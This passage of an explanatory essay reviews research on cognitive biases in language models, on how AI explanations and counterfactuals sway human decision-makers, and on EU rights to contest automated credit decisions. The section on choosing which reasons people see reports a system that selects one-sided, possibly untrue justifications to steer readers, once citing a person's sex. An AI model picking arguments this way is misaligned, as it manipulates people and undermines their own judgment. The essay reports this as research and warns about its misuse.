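Kraishan tested both predictions with 30 vignettes, short descriptions of decisions a manager might face. Five vignettes covered each of six biases, and each vignette had one version with the irrelevant feature and one without. The seven models came from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning and a non-reasoning version, and GPT-5.1, which can reason or answer directly. The models answered each version of each vignette ten times under each setting, for a total of 12,350 answers.

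The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their scores were slightly further from zero, in either direction, in all four families, but the average difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance (p = .157).

Longer reasoning did not reliably help either, though the test was less thorough than planned. Kraishan set reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens, which are the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Claude stayed within the limits but averaged only 437 to 620 tokens, far below the larger ones. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, while DeepSeek and Qwen often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the amount of reasoning each model actually produced. Claude's bias stayed about the same from no reasoning to about 800 tokens, and no model's bias fell reliably. These results don't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning,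 because the longest averages were only about 3,400 tokens.

The direction of the biases was more surprising:

| Bias | Usual effect on people | Average score | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | The same facts lead to different choices when worded differently | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | No |
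| Confirmation | People favour evidence that fits their beliefs | −0.139 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | People stick with a failing plan they have invested in | −0.070 | No |
| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more likely | −0.035 | No |

Only anchoring leaned in the same direction as in humans. On Tomas's scale, a score of 0.163 would raise his estimated risk by about 16 percentage points. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation leaned the opposite way in all seven models. But with just five vignettes per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable.

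The largest reversal, −0.586 for loss aversion, is also the hardest to interpret. Kraishan points out that we would expect this result from someone who always chooses the option with the highest average payoff. But irrelevant features don't sway such a person, so they should score zero on a test that changes only those features. If this explanation is right, the two versions of the loss-aversion vignettes must differ in something relevant, and the score does not measure a bias.

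Kraishan did not give the vignettes to people, either. The "human direction" is the one psychological theory predicts, and people might not have followed it in these stories. Ying and colleagues warn that many tests of human-like AI have this gap. When they gave 117 people questions from nine well-known tests, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time on average.

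Still, the framing result is hard to dismiss because it appeared in all seven models. Kraishan suggests that heavy training to give rational answers may have made the models overcorrect, but the experiment did not test this. The result is compatible with Knipper and colleagues' finding that reasoning models resist framing, because their method would count many reversed answers as unbiased. None of the models Kraishan tested is among today's strongest, which may show a different pattern.

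Other evidence suggests that writing out reasoning does not reliably reduce bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which four small models explained their reasoning before choosing between options. Their preference for options in a particular position became stronger in all four models, and in Qwen3-8B it also changed direction. The explanations may have rationalised choices that position had already influenced, which would fit the earlier evidence that written reasoning often leaves out what changed an answer.

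### Can instructions remove a bias?

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five vignettes, but the effect narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = .057). With only five vignettes, all the scores would move in the same direction by chance about one time in 16, even if the instruction did nothing.

The effect was also small. Restating the numbers lowered the anchoring score by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth. Tomas's estimated risk would be about 15 points too high instead of 16. Kraishan reasonably presents the instruction as an easy measure worth testing, but a bank could not rely on it.

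A more direct warning about bias can make some answers worse. Huang and colleagues found that prompts designed to counter bias made models much less likely to favour the first option in opinion questions, but slightly worsened their answers to judgment questions, which include tests of anchoring.

Huang and colleagues also adjusted the internal activity of two of the models, Llama and Qwen, while the models answered. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. Llama lost almost none of its general ability, but Qwen's results on ordinary tests fell by as much as 19 percentage points when the adjustment targeted judgment biases.

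### Looking for the wrong errors

A loan officer who has learned about cognitive biases may look for them in a language model, especially if the model's reasons read like a colleague's. Looking for anchoring is sensible, but looking for framing effects could make matters worse.

Suppose Nora's file includes the sentence "nine in ten borrowers like her repay". With neutral wording, the model would put her risk of default at 10 percent. Its framing bias runs opposite to a person's, so the positive wording raises its estimate to 13 percent. The officer assumes that the wording has lowered the estimate, as it would a person's, and adds 3 points to compensate. This brings the estimate to 16 percent and doubles the error from 3 points to 6.

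Even a careful test can miss this if it checks only for the human bias. If the bank tests only whether positive wording makes the model underestimate risk, it will find that it doesn't, and may conclude that wording has no effect. The bank should run the same files with "nine in ten repay" and "one in ten defaults", and look for a difference in either direction. It also needs to test each model it uses separately, since the size of a bias varies between models.

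The three-question tree would pass all of these tests because it doesn't use the wording of the file or Nora's place in the queue. A language model can take account of far more of the relevant information in her file, but it also processes the irrelevant details, which could affect its decision.

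## Do arguments and "what ifs" bias the people who read them?

Even if a system is unbiased, its explanations can bias the officer who reads them. A "what if" can describe the system correctly and still give her a wrong idea about the applicant.

### From "what if" to "because"

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. Their advice covered nine facts about him, such as whether he had an advanced degree, wore expensive clothes or owned an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these facts to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. A third group also read a counterfactual for each fact, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

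Everyone then answered two main questions about each fact on a scale from 0 to 100. For the office plant, these were whether they would expect people who have one to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of earning more. The answers can reasonably differ. For example, someone who rents a penthouse probably has a high salary, but renting one won't get Tom a raise.

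The people who read counterfactuals recommended such changes more strongly than either of the other groups. But they did not rate the facts as significantly better predictors of salary than the people who saw only the AI's prediction did. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals led people to see the facts as causes. The effect was small, with a person's group accounting for only about 3 percent of the variation in answers (η² = .03). It did not appear for education or working in the private or public sector, which people already saw as causes of higher pay.

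In a second experiment, with 271 people, some also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes a higher salary. The note brought recommendations back down to the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals. This is encouraging for such a simple remedy, but people saw the note again just before they answered, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. It is also uncertain whether an officer would still notice the note after handling many files.

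Loans are slightly different, because changing the application does change the bank's decision, but a reader could still draw a false conclusion about what makes people repay. Suppose a bank's system has learned that customers with a landline repay more often, perhaps because they tend to be older and more settled. The bank could truthfully tell Nora that it would have lent to her if she'd had a landline. But getting one would not make her more likely to repay, and a loan officer who read this explanation often might start to believe that it would.

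The choice of alternative also affects how important a cause seems. Byrne describes a story about a runner who loses a race by milliseconds after a legal painkiller makes her tired. People judged that the painkiller played a larger part in her defeat when another without this side effect was available than when the alternative had the same side effect.

Nora's bank could give either impression with true statements. It could tell an officer that Nora would have got the loan with €600 more a month, or that it would have refused her even with €500 more. Her score would have been 10 in the first case and 9 in the second. If the officer reacts as people did to the runner's story, she will think income matters more after reading the first statement than after the second.

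"What ifs" may also make a refusal look like the applicant's own fault. Catellani and Piastra (2025), in *Biases and debiasing in human and artificial intelligence*, describe an experiment about a doctor with two treatments, one of which works twice as often as the other. In one version the doctor chose the better treatment, and in the other the patient's allergy left only the worse one. The patient lost some hearing in both versions, but people thought the doctor who had a choice did more to cause the loss, even though the choice was correct. A "what if" about the amount Nora requested draws attention to her choice in the same way, although correcting the bank's mistake would also have got her the loan.

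### Imagined excuses

Hypotheticals can make a bad decision seem more acceptable. In experiments that Byrne describes, people rated how morally acceptable various acts were, from 0 to 100. In one case, an airline passenger who did not want to sit next to a Muslim passenger told the stewardess to move that person. People generally rated such acts at about 5 to 10. After completing the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…", they rated the same acts at about 45 to 50.

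They had learned no new facts in between. Some had imagined that the Muslim passenger had been rude, and others that the passenger had acted suspiciously. The ratings rose even when people had only 20 seconds to read about the act and think of an excuse. The ratings stayed low among people who instead had to label the behaviour, for example as racism.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers asked people for the second rating "given the circumstances they had just considered". Objecting to a neighbour for being rude is different from objecting to one for being Muslim, so a milder rating may be a sensible answer to a changed question. The experiments show how quickly people can come up with an excuse, but not that they would apply the milder judgment to the original case.

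A reader may assume that a machine has some evidence for the excuses it offers, whereas people who invent an excuse themselves know that they made it up. Suppose the bank's system refuses Tomas and adds that this would be reasonable if his employer were about to close. Nothing in his file suggests that it is, but the officer may wonder why the system mentioned it and end up judging Tomas as if he were about to lose his job. A language model could write a plausible excuse of this kind for almost any decision.

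The experiments on moral judgment did not test excuses from a machine. The nearest evidence comes from the puzzle about two disease programmes. About half of people switched when a human expert recommended it, only slightly more than in the experiment where an AI's counterfactual worked best. An AI with a well-chosen counterfactual can apparently be almost as persuasive as an expert.

### Wording, detail and order

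Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, studied how a model's choice of words affects medical decisions. They had 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answer medical exam questions, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and then change their answers if they wished. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, but an average of 2.81 percent of answers changed from right to wrong.

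One patient had a build-up of earwax but could hear well. A participant gave up the right answer after the model suggested that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign of loss aversion, because the wording made a possible harm stand out. The most common pattern in people's stated reasons was deference to the AI as a reliable source, found in 58.9 percent of the cases the researchers classified.

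They define the cost of a poorly chosen wording as

$$R^*_\ell-R_\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the wording, $R_\ell$ is how well people decide after reading it, and $R^*_\ell$ is how well a perfectly rational reader would decide with the same information. Suppose officers decide 60 of 100 loans correctly by themselves and 70 with a model's analysis, while a perfectly rational reader would decide 80 correctly. The analysis adds ten correct decisions, but the officers still fall ten short of the rational reader. This gap includes every failure to use the information, even skipping half of the text, so it does not measure the effect of wording alone.

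The experiment did not isolate the effect of wording either, because it did not compare two phrasings of the same information. The link to wording depends on the reasons people gave after learning the correct answers, and people are often wrong about such reasons, as the shoppers with the identical stockings were. A better clue is that people abandoned a right answer 5.6 percent of the time even when the model's answer was also right, so something other than the model's conclusion must have misled them. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues varied only the wording and found that it affected decisions, but they used language models in place of human readers.

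Irrelevant detail can also persuade people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, deliberately built a model that predicts that all Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8 percent of the time.

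In the experiment, 83 people judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic information about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. The profiles of similar candidates helped to hide it, because they showed those candidates' real exam results but not what the model would have predicted for them.

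The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other two groups. They also followed its wrong predictions more often, 89.3 percent compared with 75.3 percent. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 raised problems with race or gender, more than in the other groups, but nobody worked out the whole rule.

The extra detail made people go along with the model more than it convinced them that the model was fair. They rated it as fairer across races, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.9, but their ratings of its gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly from the first group's.

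A "what if" that changed a candidate's race would have shown that the model relied on race, as with the law students' predicted grades, so this is not an argument against "what ifs". The screen showed a lot about the candidate and the model, but not the reason for the prediction.

A third possible influence is the order in which people see a system do well or badly. Nourani and colleagues had found that people who saw a system do well at first relied on it too much afterwards. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box marking where a fictitious AI had supposedly detected a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

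In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60 percent of the 40 images for every group, but its mistakes came mostly early for one group, mostly late for another, and evenly throughout for a third. People who saw the mistakes early were slightly less willing to accept wrong boxes on difficult images. Their final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19 percent, compared with 24 percent in the other groups. The order of the mistakes did not affect how accurate or trustworthy participants thought the AI was.

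In the second experiment, the AI's accuracy differed between groups in the first session, and the researchers then told everyone that they were updating it. The second session was the same for all groups, and they did not differ in how much they agreed with the AI or trusted it. Pesenti and colleagues reasonably conclude that order is not a serious problem for people who correct a system case by case. However, they varied the order of the AI's mistakes, not the order of arguments, so an officer might still judge Tomas more harshly if she reads the reasons for refusing him first.

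### Deciding first and considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a now well-known remedy for one-sided reading. They gave people with firm views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People told to be fair and unbiased still found the study on their own side more convincing. It worked better to have people ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed the other way.

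An officer could ask herself whether she would take Nora's late payments as seriously if the system had recommended lending. Considering the opposite in this way tests her own standards, because the facts stay the same and only the conclusion they are supposed to support changes. This differs from imagining an excuse, where people look for a version of the facts that would make a decision acceptable.

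She could also decide before she sees the system's advice, so that it can't anchor her first judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study, reports such anchoring in pathology, where software helps analyse tissue samples. People's judgments shifted moderately towards an AI's predictions whether or not the AI was accurate, and shifted further under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct its errors when this took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

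Making people think first has modest results. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on three ways of doing this, including having people decide before they see the advice. The measures slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve people's performance. Participants also liked these measures least.

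Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, then wrong | 62 of 1,193 | 94 of 203 |
| Wrong at first, then right | 200 of 481 | 19 of 283 |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people gave up 46 percent of the answers they had initially gotten right. Their overall accuracy rose only from 64.6 to 67.5 percent, although the AI was right 77.5 percent of the time. Answering first did not protect them very well. But everyone in this study answered before seeing the advice, so the study can't show whether people would have done even worse if they had seen it from the start.

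Chen and colleagues then added one of six kinds of support, including questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's advice, which is similar to considering the opposite. These questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .302), but with only 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes removing the recommendation. He imagines two friends who give good advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you suggest. Miller calls systems like Prudence "evaluative AI".

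He argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option, and that the explanation then only supports that option. Even a contrastive explanation gives the officer reasons why lending to Nora is not the best answer, but not reasons why it might be. With evaluative AI, the officer might start by proposing a refusal. The system would list the late payments and the size of the loan as reasons to refuse, and Nora's income and six years in one job as reasons not to. The officer could then ask about lending €14,000 instead.

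Miller does not want people to suppress their intuition. He thinks experts use it to find likely options, which they then examine. He cites a study in which intuition worked better than systematic hypothesis testing for diagnosing digestive diseases. He intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person responsible has time to explore the options.

When he described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That may be weak evidence of what they would choose at work, given how Buçinca's participants felt about having to think harder. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

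Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea using a measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, it is

$$w=\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not }h)}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, such as "Nora will default", and $e$ is a piece of evidence. The formula compares how common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose 30 percent of borrowers who default have paid late twice, but 10 percent of those who repay have. The weight is ln 3, or 1.10, so Nora's late payments are evidence that she will default. If 20 percent of defaulters and 40 percent of repayers have held one job for six years, Nora's six years in one job have a weight of ln 0.5, or −0.69, and are evidence against default.

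Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when they saw evidence for and against each hypothesis than when they saw a recommendation. With the evidence, people were slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right, but the gain in accuracy suggests that this was worth it.

Evidence of this kind can still mislead, because the list shows which outcome each fact supports but not how likely a default was to begin with. If the two facts about Nora are independent, their weights add up to 0.41 in favour of default, and an officer might take this as a recommendation to refuse. But if 5 percent of all borrowers default, the evidence raises Nora's risk to just 7 percent.

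Lower reliance is not always a good sign, either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of breaking an AI's advice into parts. The AI was right in 75 percent of trials, and people overrode it in 30.5 percent. About two-thirds of the advice they rejected was right. They were therefore wrong in at least 36 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent if they had always followed the AI. The displays changed how often people followed the advice, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

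### Choosing which reasons people see

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added a language model's reasons to the recommendations of a simpler AI model. People predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact in a case might have led to the simpler model's recommendation. GPT-4 had no information about how that model worked, so its analyses were plausible justifications rather than accounts of how the model actually reached its recommendations.

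In the first experiment, with 284 people, the analyses had no significant effect on accuracy, overreliance or the rejection of correct advice. This was true whether people saw all of them at once or one at a time in random order. Li and colleagues then wrote a program to choose which analyses to show. It first estimates the best answer by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would decide alone. It then looks for the analyses most likely to move the person towards that target. In simplified form, the immediate value of an analysis is

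$$u=\ln\frac{P(\text{target decision after reading it})}{P(\text{target decision before reading it})}$$

Suppose the target is to refuse Tomas, and an officer is 40 percent likely to refuse him. If an analysis of his debts would raise this to 60 percent, its value is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If an analysis of his contract would raise it to 50 percent, its value is ln 1.25, or 0.22. Based on these values, the program would choose the analysis of his debts, although its choice also depends on what it could show next. The formula does not account for whether an analysis is true.

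Li and colleagues tested the program with new groups, 844 people in all. Those who saw the chosen analyses followed wrong recommendations less often in both tasks. They also predicted incomes more accurately than people who saw only the recommendation. They predicted reoffending more accurately than people who saw every analysis or a random selection, but not reliably more accurately than people who saw only the recommendation.

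The program achieved this by being one-sided. In the income task, 64 percent of the analyses it showed supported the AI's recommendation when it was set to make people follow the recommendation, compared with 11 percent when it was set to make them reject it. One of the analyses it used most often to persuade people that someone had a high income was that the person was male. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups. The program weighed the reasons for readers instead of making them better at weighing reasons themselves, so their safety depended on the program's target.

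### Warning people about bias

Explanations could also alert people to bias directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people decided whether to grant parole to invented prisoners whose profiles were based on real criminal records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the AI and the charts, and made half the recommendations wrong.

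For each participant, they measured how much accuracy differed between Black and white prisoners and between men and women. These gaps became much smaller, but people also made more decisions in some conditions than in others:

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and bias charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
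| Gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

A person who makes eight decisions judges four Black and four white prisoners, so one extra mistake in either group creates a gap of 25 points. With 32 decisions, the gap would be about 6 points. The last row gives the average gap for someone who has no bias and is right 60 percent of the time. The gaps in the study are no larger than this, so they are weak evidence that people were biased, let alone that the charts made them fairer. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

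They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45 to 63 percent. The 45 percent figure is probably an average of each person's share, including people who refused very few prisoners. Half of the prisoners had gone on to reoffend, so people who were right 60 percent of the time must have been right in more than half of their refusals overall. The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and people found the system harder to use with them.

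### What the reader has to do

Hypotheticals are most likely to reduce bias when they prompt readers to test a judgment they have already made. For example, a loan officer can ask whether the prediction would change if the applicant were white, or whether the same late payments would worry her if the system had recommended lending. Hypotheticals are likely to increase bias when she treats an unchecked assumption as a fact about the applicant or mistakes a correlation for a cause.

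Arguments help most when the officer is still deciding, sees the best evidence on each side, and can look up the facts behind it. They are riskier when a system has already produced an answer and then selects reasons to support it, even if each reason is true.

In Nora's case, the officer would read the file, write down a provisional decision, and only then ask for the evidence on both sides. If the officer is inclined to refuse, she should check the two late payments most carefully, because they support what she already thinks, and the bank's mistake is in that evidence. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure. It would also take longer than reading a recommendation, so a bank might reserve it for large loans and close cases.

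## Can people use these explanations to contest a decision?

If the officer signs Nora's refusal without noticing the wrongly booked payment, Nora will have to challenge the refusal herself. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it and have it changed on good grounds. To do that, Nora needs evidence that the bank made a mistake and someone who is required to act on that evidence.

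### What European law gives an applicant

Suppose Nora and Tomas live in the European Union. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 22, as it stood in February 2025, a bank may decide this way if a contract makes it necessary, if the customer explicitly agrees, or if a law allows it and includes protections for the customer. When the bank relies on the contract or on her agreement, Nora has the right to have a person step in, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also get a copy of her data and "meaningful information about the logic involved".

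Article 86 of the AI Act, a newer EU law, adds a right to an explanation. The right applies to decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used for credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Applicants may not be able to use this right yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. The new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date may not have changed. But it applies only to high-risk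 systems, and the EU postponed the rules for those systems.

### What the Court of Justice requires

For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court explained what the regulation requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

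The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its assessment of CK. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. This information indicated that her credit was very good, yet the assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the 2019 ruling, and a Viennese court asked the Court of Justice exactly what the company had to disclose to her.

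The Court ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court held that the main purpose of this right is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision.

Because of the word "actually", a sensible-sounding explanation is not enough if it is unfaithful. CK's did not even fit the result.

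In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court also says that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This supports counterfactual explanations but does not require them.

Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. The authority or court can then also compare the explanation with the real procedure.

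State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether existing types of explanation would let a customer exercise these rights. Nine GDPR experts answered a questionnaire as if they were a bank's legal adviser, and the researchers then held six interviews. The experts saw an AI system's credit refusals explained in several ways, such as charts showing how much each fact had counted and tables of altered applications that would have been approved. They generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand.

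A small majority considered the counterfactual tables suitable for contesting a decision, but the experts judged them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. Only six experts saw these tables, so their comments are more useful than their votes, which are weak evidence of what lawyers in general think. One expected the tables to please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but could not see how they would help detect discrimination. Another comment was that most of the explanations did not contain the arguments a person would want to make. An expert also wrote that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", as Nora could with her bank statement.

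### A better result next time, or a correction now

Nora could use an explanation to get a different result next time, which researchers call recourse, or to show that this result was wrong. "You would have got the loan if you had asked for €14,000" helps directly with recourse, but it is based on the assumption that the bank was right to refuse her €20,000.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that using these explanations to contest a decision is much harder than using them for recourse. A bank has little reason to hide how an applicant could qualify, but it may prefer that she doesn't find its mistakes. A single explanation is also unlikely to serve both purposes, because a "what if" for recourse has to mention something she can change, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns something she can't, such as her race or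 age.

They also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They ask only whether counterfactuals can provide enough evidence to start a review, and they consider three kinds of fault.

An explanation such as "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" may be enough by itself for a discrimination complaint, but applicants often need more. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, did badly on employers' personality tests and did not get interviews for low-skill service jobs. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness explained the result and had little to do with how well he would work.

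The usual search for the smallest change that would reverse a decision may miss a counterfactual that points to discrimination. If an applicant would have got the job with one more year of experience, the program may report that and stop, even though being white would also have got him the job. Huang and Grote argue convincingly that he should be able to rely on either counterfactual. Checking every possibility is laborious because characteristics have to be tested together as well as separately. For example, a model might accept a white man but reject both a white woman and a black man. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

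In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that it would have predicted a lower risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so this pattern does not fit him. Huang and Grote think he could use the counterfactual to argue that he is one of the few people the model gets wrong, though he would need a good deal of medical knowledge to see this.

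The example also shows a limit they do not discuss. Thalassemia itself often causes anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction might be right even though the reason behind it is wrong. Yaojun has grounds for a review, but the review might confirm the result.

**Wrong data.** Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank refuses because its records wrongly show that her debts are too high for her income. A counterfactual that gives the highest acceptable ratio of debt to income would let her spot the mistake, because hers is already lower. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote conclude that it would be easier and more reliable to show her the record and ask if it is correct. The same is true for Nora, who could use her right to a copy of her data without any explanation of the formula.

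Huang and Grote would improve applicants' chances by letting them put several "what ifs" of their own to the system, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. Behm could then ask about the personality test and his race instead of relying on whatever the employer chose to tell him. The number of questions would need a limit, because the answers could reveal private data or the model itself. Tomas, for example, could work out his first bank's whole rule from two "what ifs". Paying case workers would also remove much of the appeal of counterfactuals as a cheap form of explanation.

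### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask the harder question of what should make a bank reverse its decision. They judge the bank by its own aims. It wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who they are, so the best it can do is

$$\text{lend if } p(x)>\tau$$

Here $x$ stands for the true facts about the applicant, $p(x)$ is the real chance that someone with those facts repays, and $\tau$ (tau) is the lowest chance the bank will accept. What the bank actually does is

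$$\text{lend if } \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tilde x$ is what the bank has on file. The two rules can disagree because the model's estimate is off or because the file is wrong.

People may hope to show such a disagreement with a counterfactual and some common sense. Suppose Tomas learns that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan. He objects that the bank should treat such similar people alike, so it must have made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the two should be treated alike, there is a mistake, but not necessarily in his case.

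Suppose the bank lends only to applicants with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. Tomas's real chance is 20 percent, and the other applicant's is 26 percent. A faulty model estimates these chances at 40 and 52 percent, so it refuses Tomas and accepts the other applicant. The bank should have refused both, so the counterfactual has exposed an error "somewhere" near Tomas, but his own refusal is correct.

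The common-sense rule can also fail, because any system with a cut-off treats some nearly identical people differently. Nora's bank refuses a score of 9 and accepts a score of 10, a difference of €1,000 in the amount requested. These different outcomes don't by themselves indicate a mistake.

This argument works against counterfactuals as evidence that someone would repay, but not against Huang and Grote's clearest case, an applicant who would have succeeded if she were white. She is complaining that her race affected the decision about her, not that someone else's decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so their conclusion that these explanations can't justify a reversal does not cover discrimination. Otherwise the two papers are compatible. An error in a similar case may be a reason to look at Tomas's case again, though a weak one,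 since most models make some errors.

### What could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence.

Nora has the simplest kind of case, a wrong entry in her file. If she proves that she paid late only once, and the bank's own formula grants her the loan once the entry is corrected, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without questioning the formula it relies on. To show this, she needs to know what is in her file and what the system would decide with the true facts. Finding out what it would decide is also a "what if", but Nora chooses which fact to change and can prove the corrected version. Counterfactuals are therefore more useful for contesting decisions than the paper's title suggests. They can show that an error changed the decision, even if they are a poor way to find the error.

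New evidence can also overturn a decision. A student flagged for cheating by software might produce her drafts and handwritten notes. Tomas might show that his employer renews his contract every year, which the bank's form has no space for. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more facts does not make decisions wrong more often on average, provided that the system makes the best possible use of them. This result supports letting Tomas submit his evidence. But a bank has no tested model for whatever an applicant happens to bring, so an officer has to judge how much weight to give it, and applicants will tend to bring only what helps them.

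The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can lead to models that do equally well in tests but disagree about particular people. Suppose a bank could have used any of ten such models, of which six would refuse Tomas and four would lend to him. Whichever answer is right, at least four of the ten are wrong about him. If the bank picked its model at random, the chance that it picked one that is wrong about Tomas is therefore at least 40 percent:

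$$P(\text{wrong})\;\ge\;\min\{P(\text{lend}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

Tomas could use the models' disagreement to argue that his refusal was partly a matter of luck. But most of the models would refuse him, so it does not show that the bank should have lent to him. The disagreement is a good reason for an officer to review his case, though it is doubtful that it justifies reversing the decision without a review. Agreement between the models would also be weak evidence, because if all ten learned from the same unrepresentative loans, they might all be wrong about him in the same way.

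Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. New facts fit well under the right to give one's point of view, and wrong entries under the right to see one's data. The case is weaker for a right to question the system or to learn what other models would have decided. The Court said only that information about how different data would have affected the decision could be appropriate.

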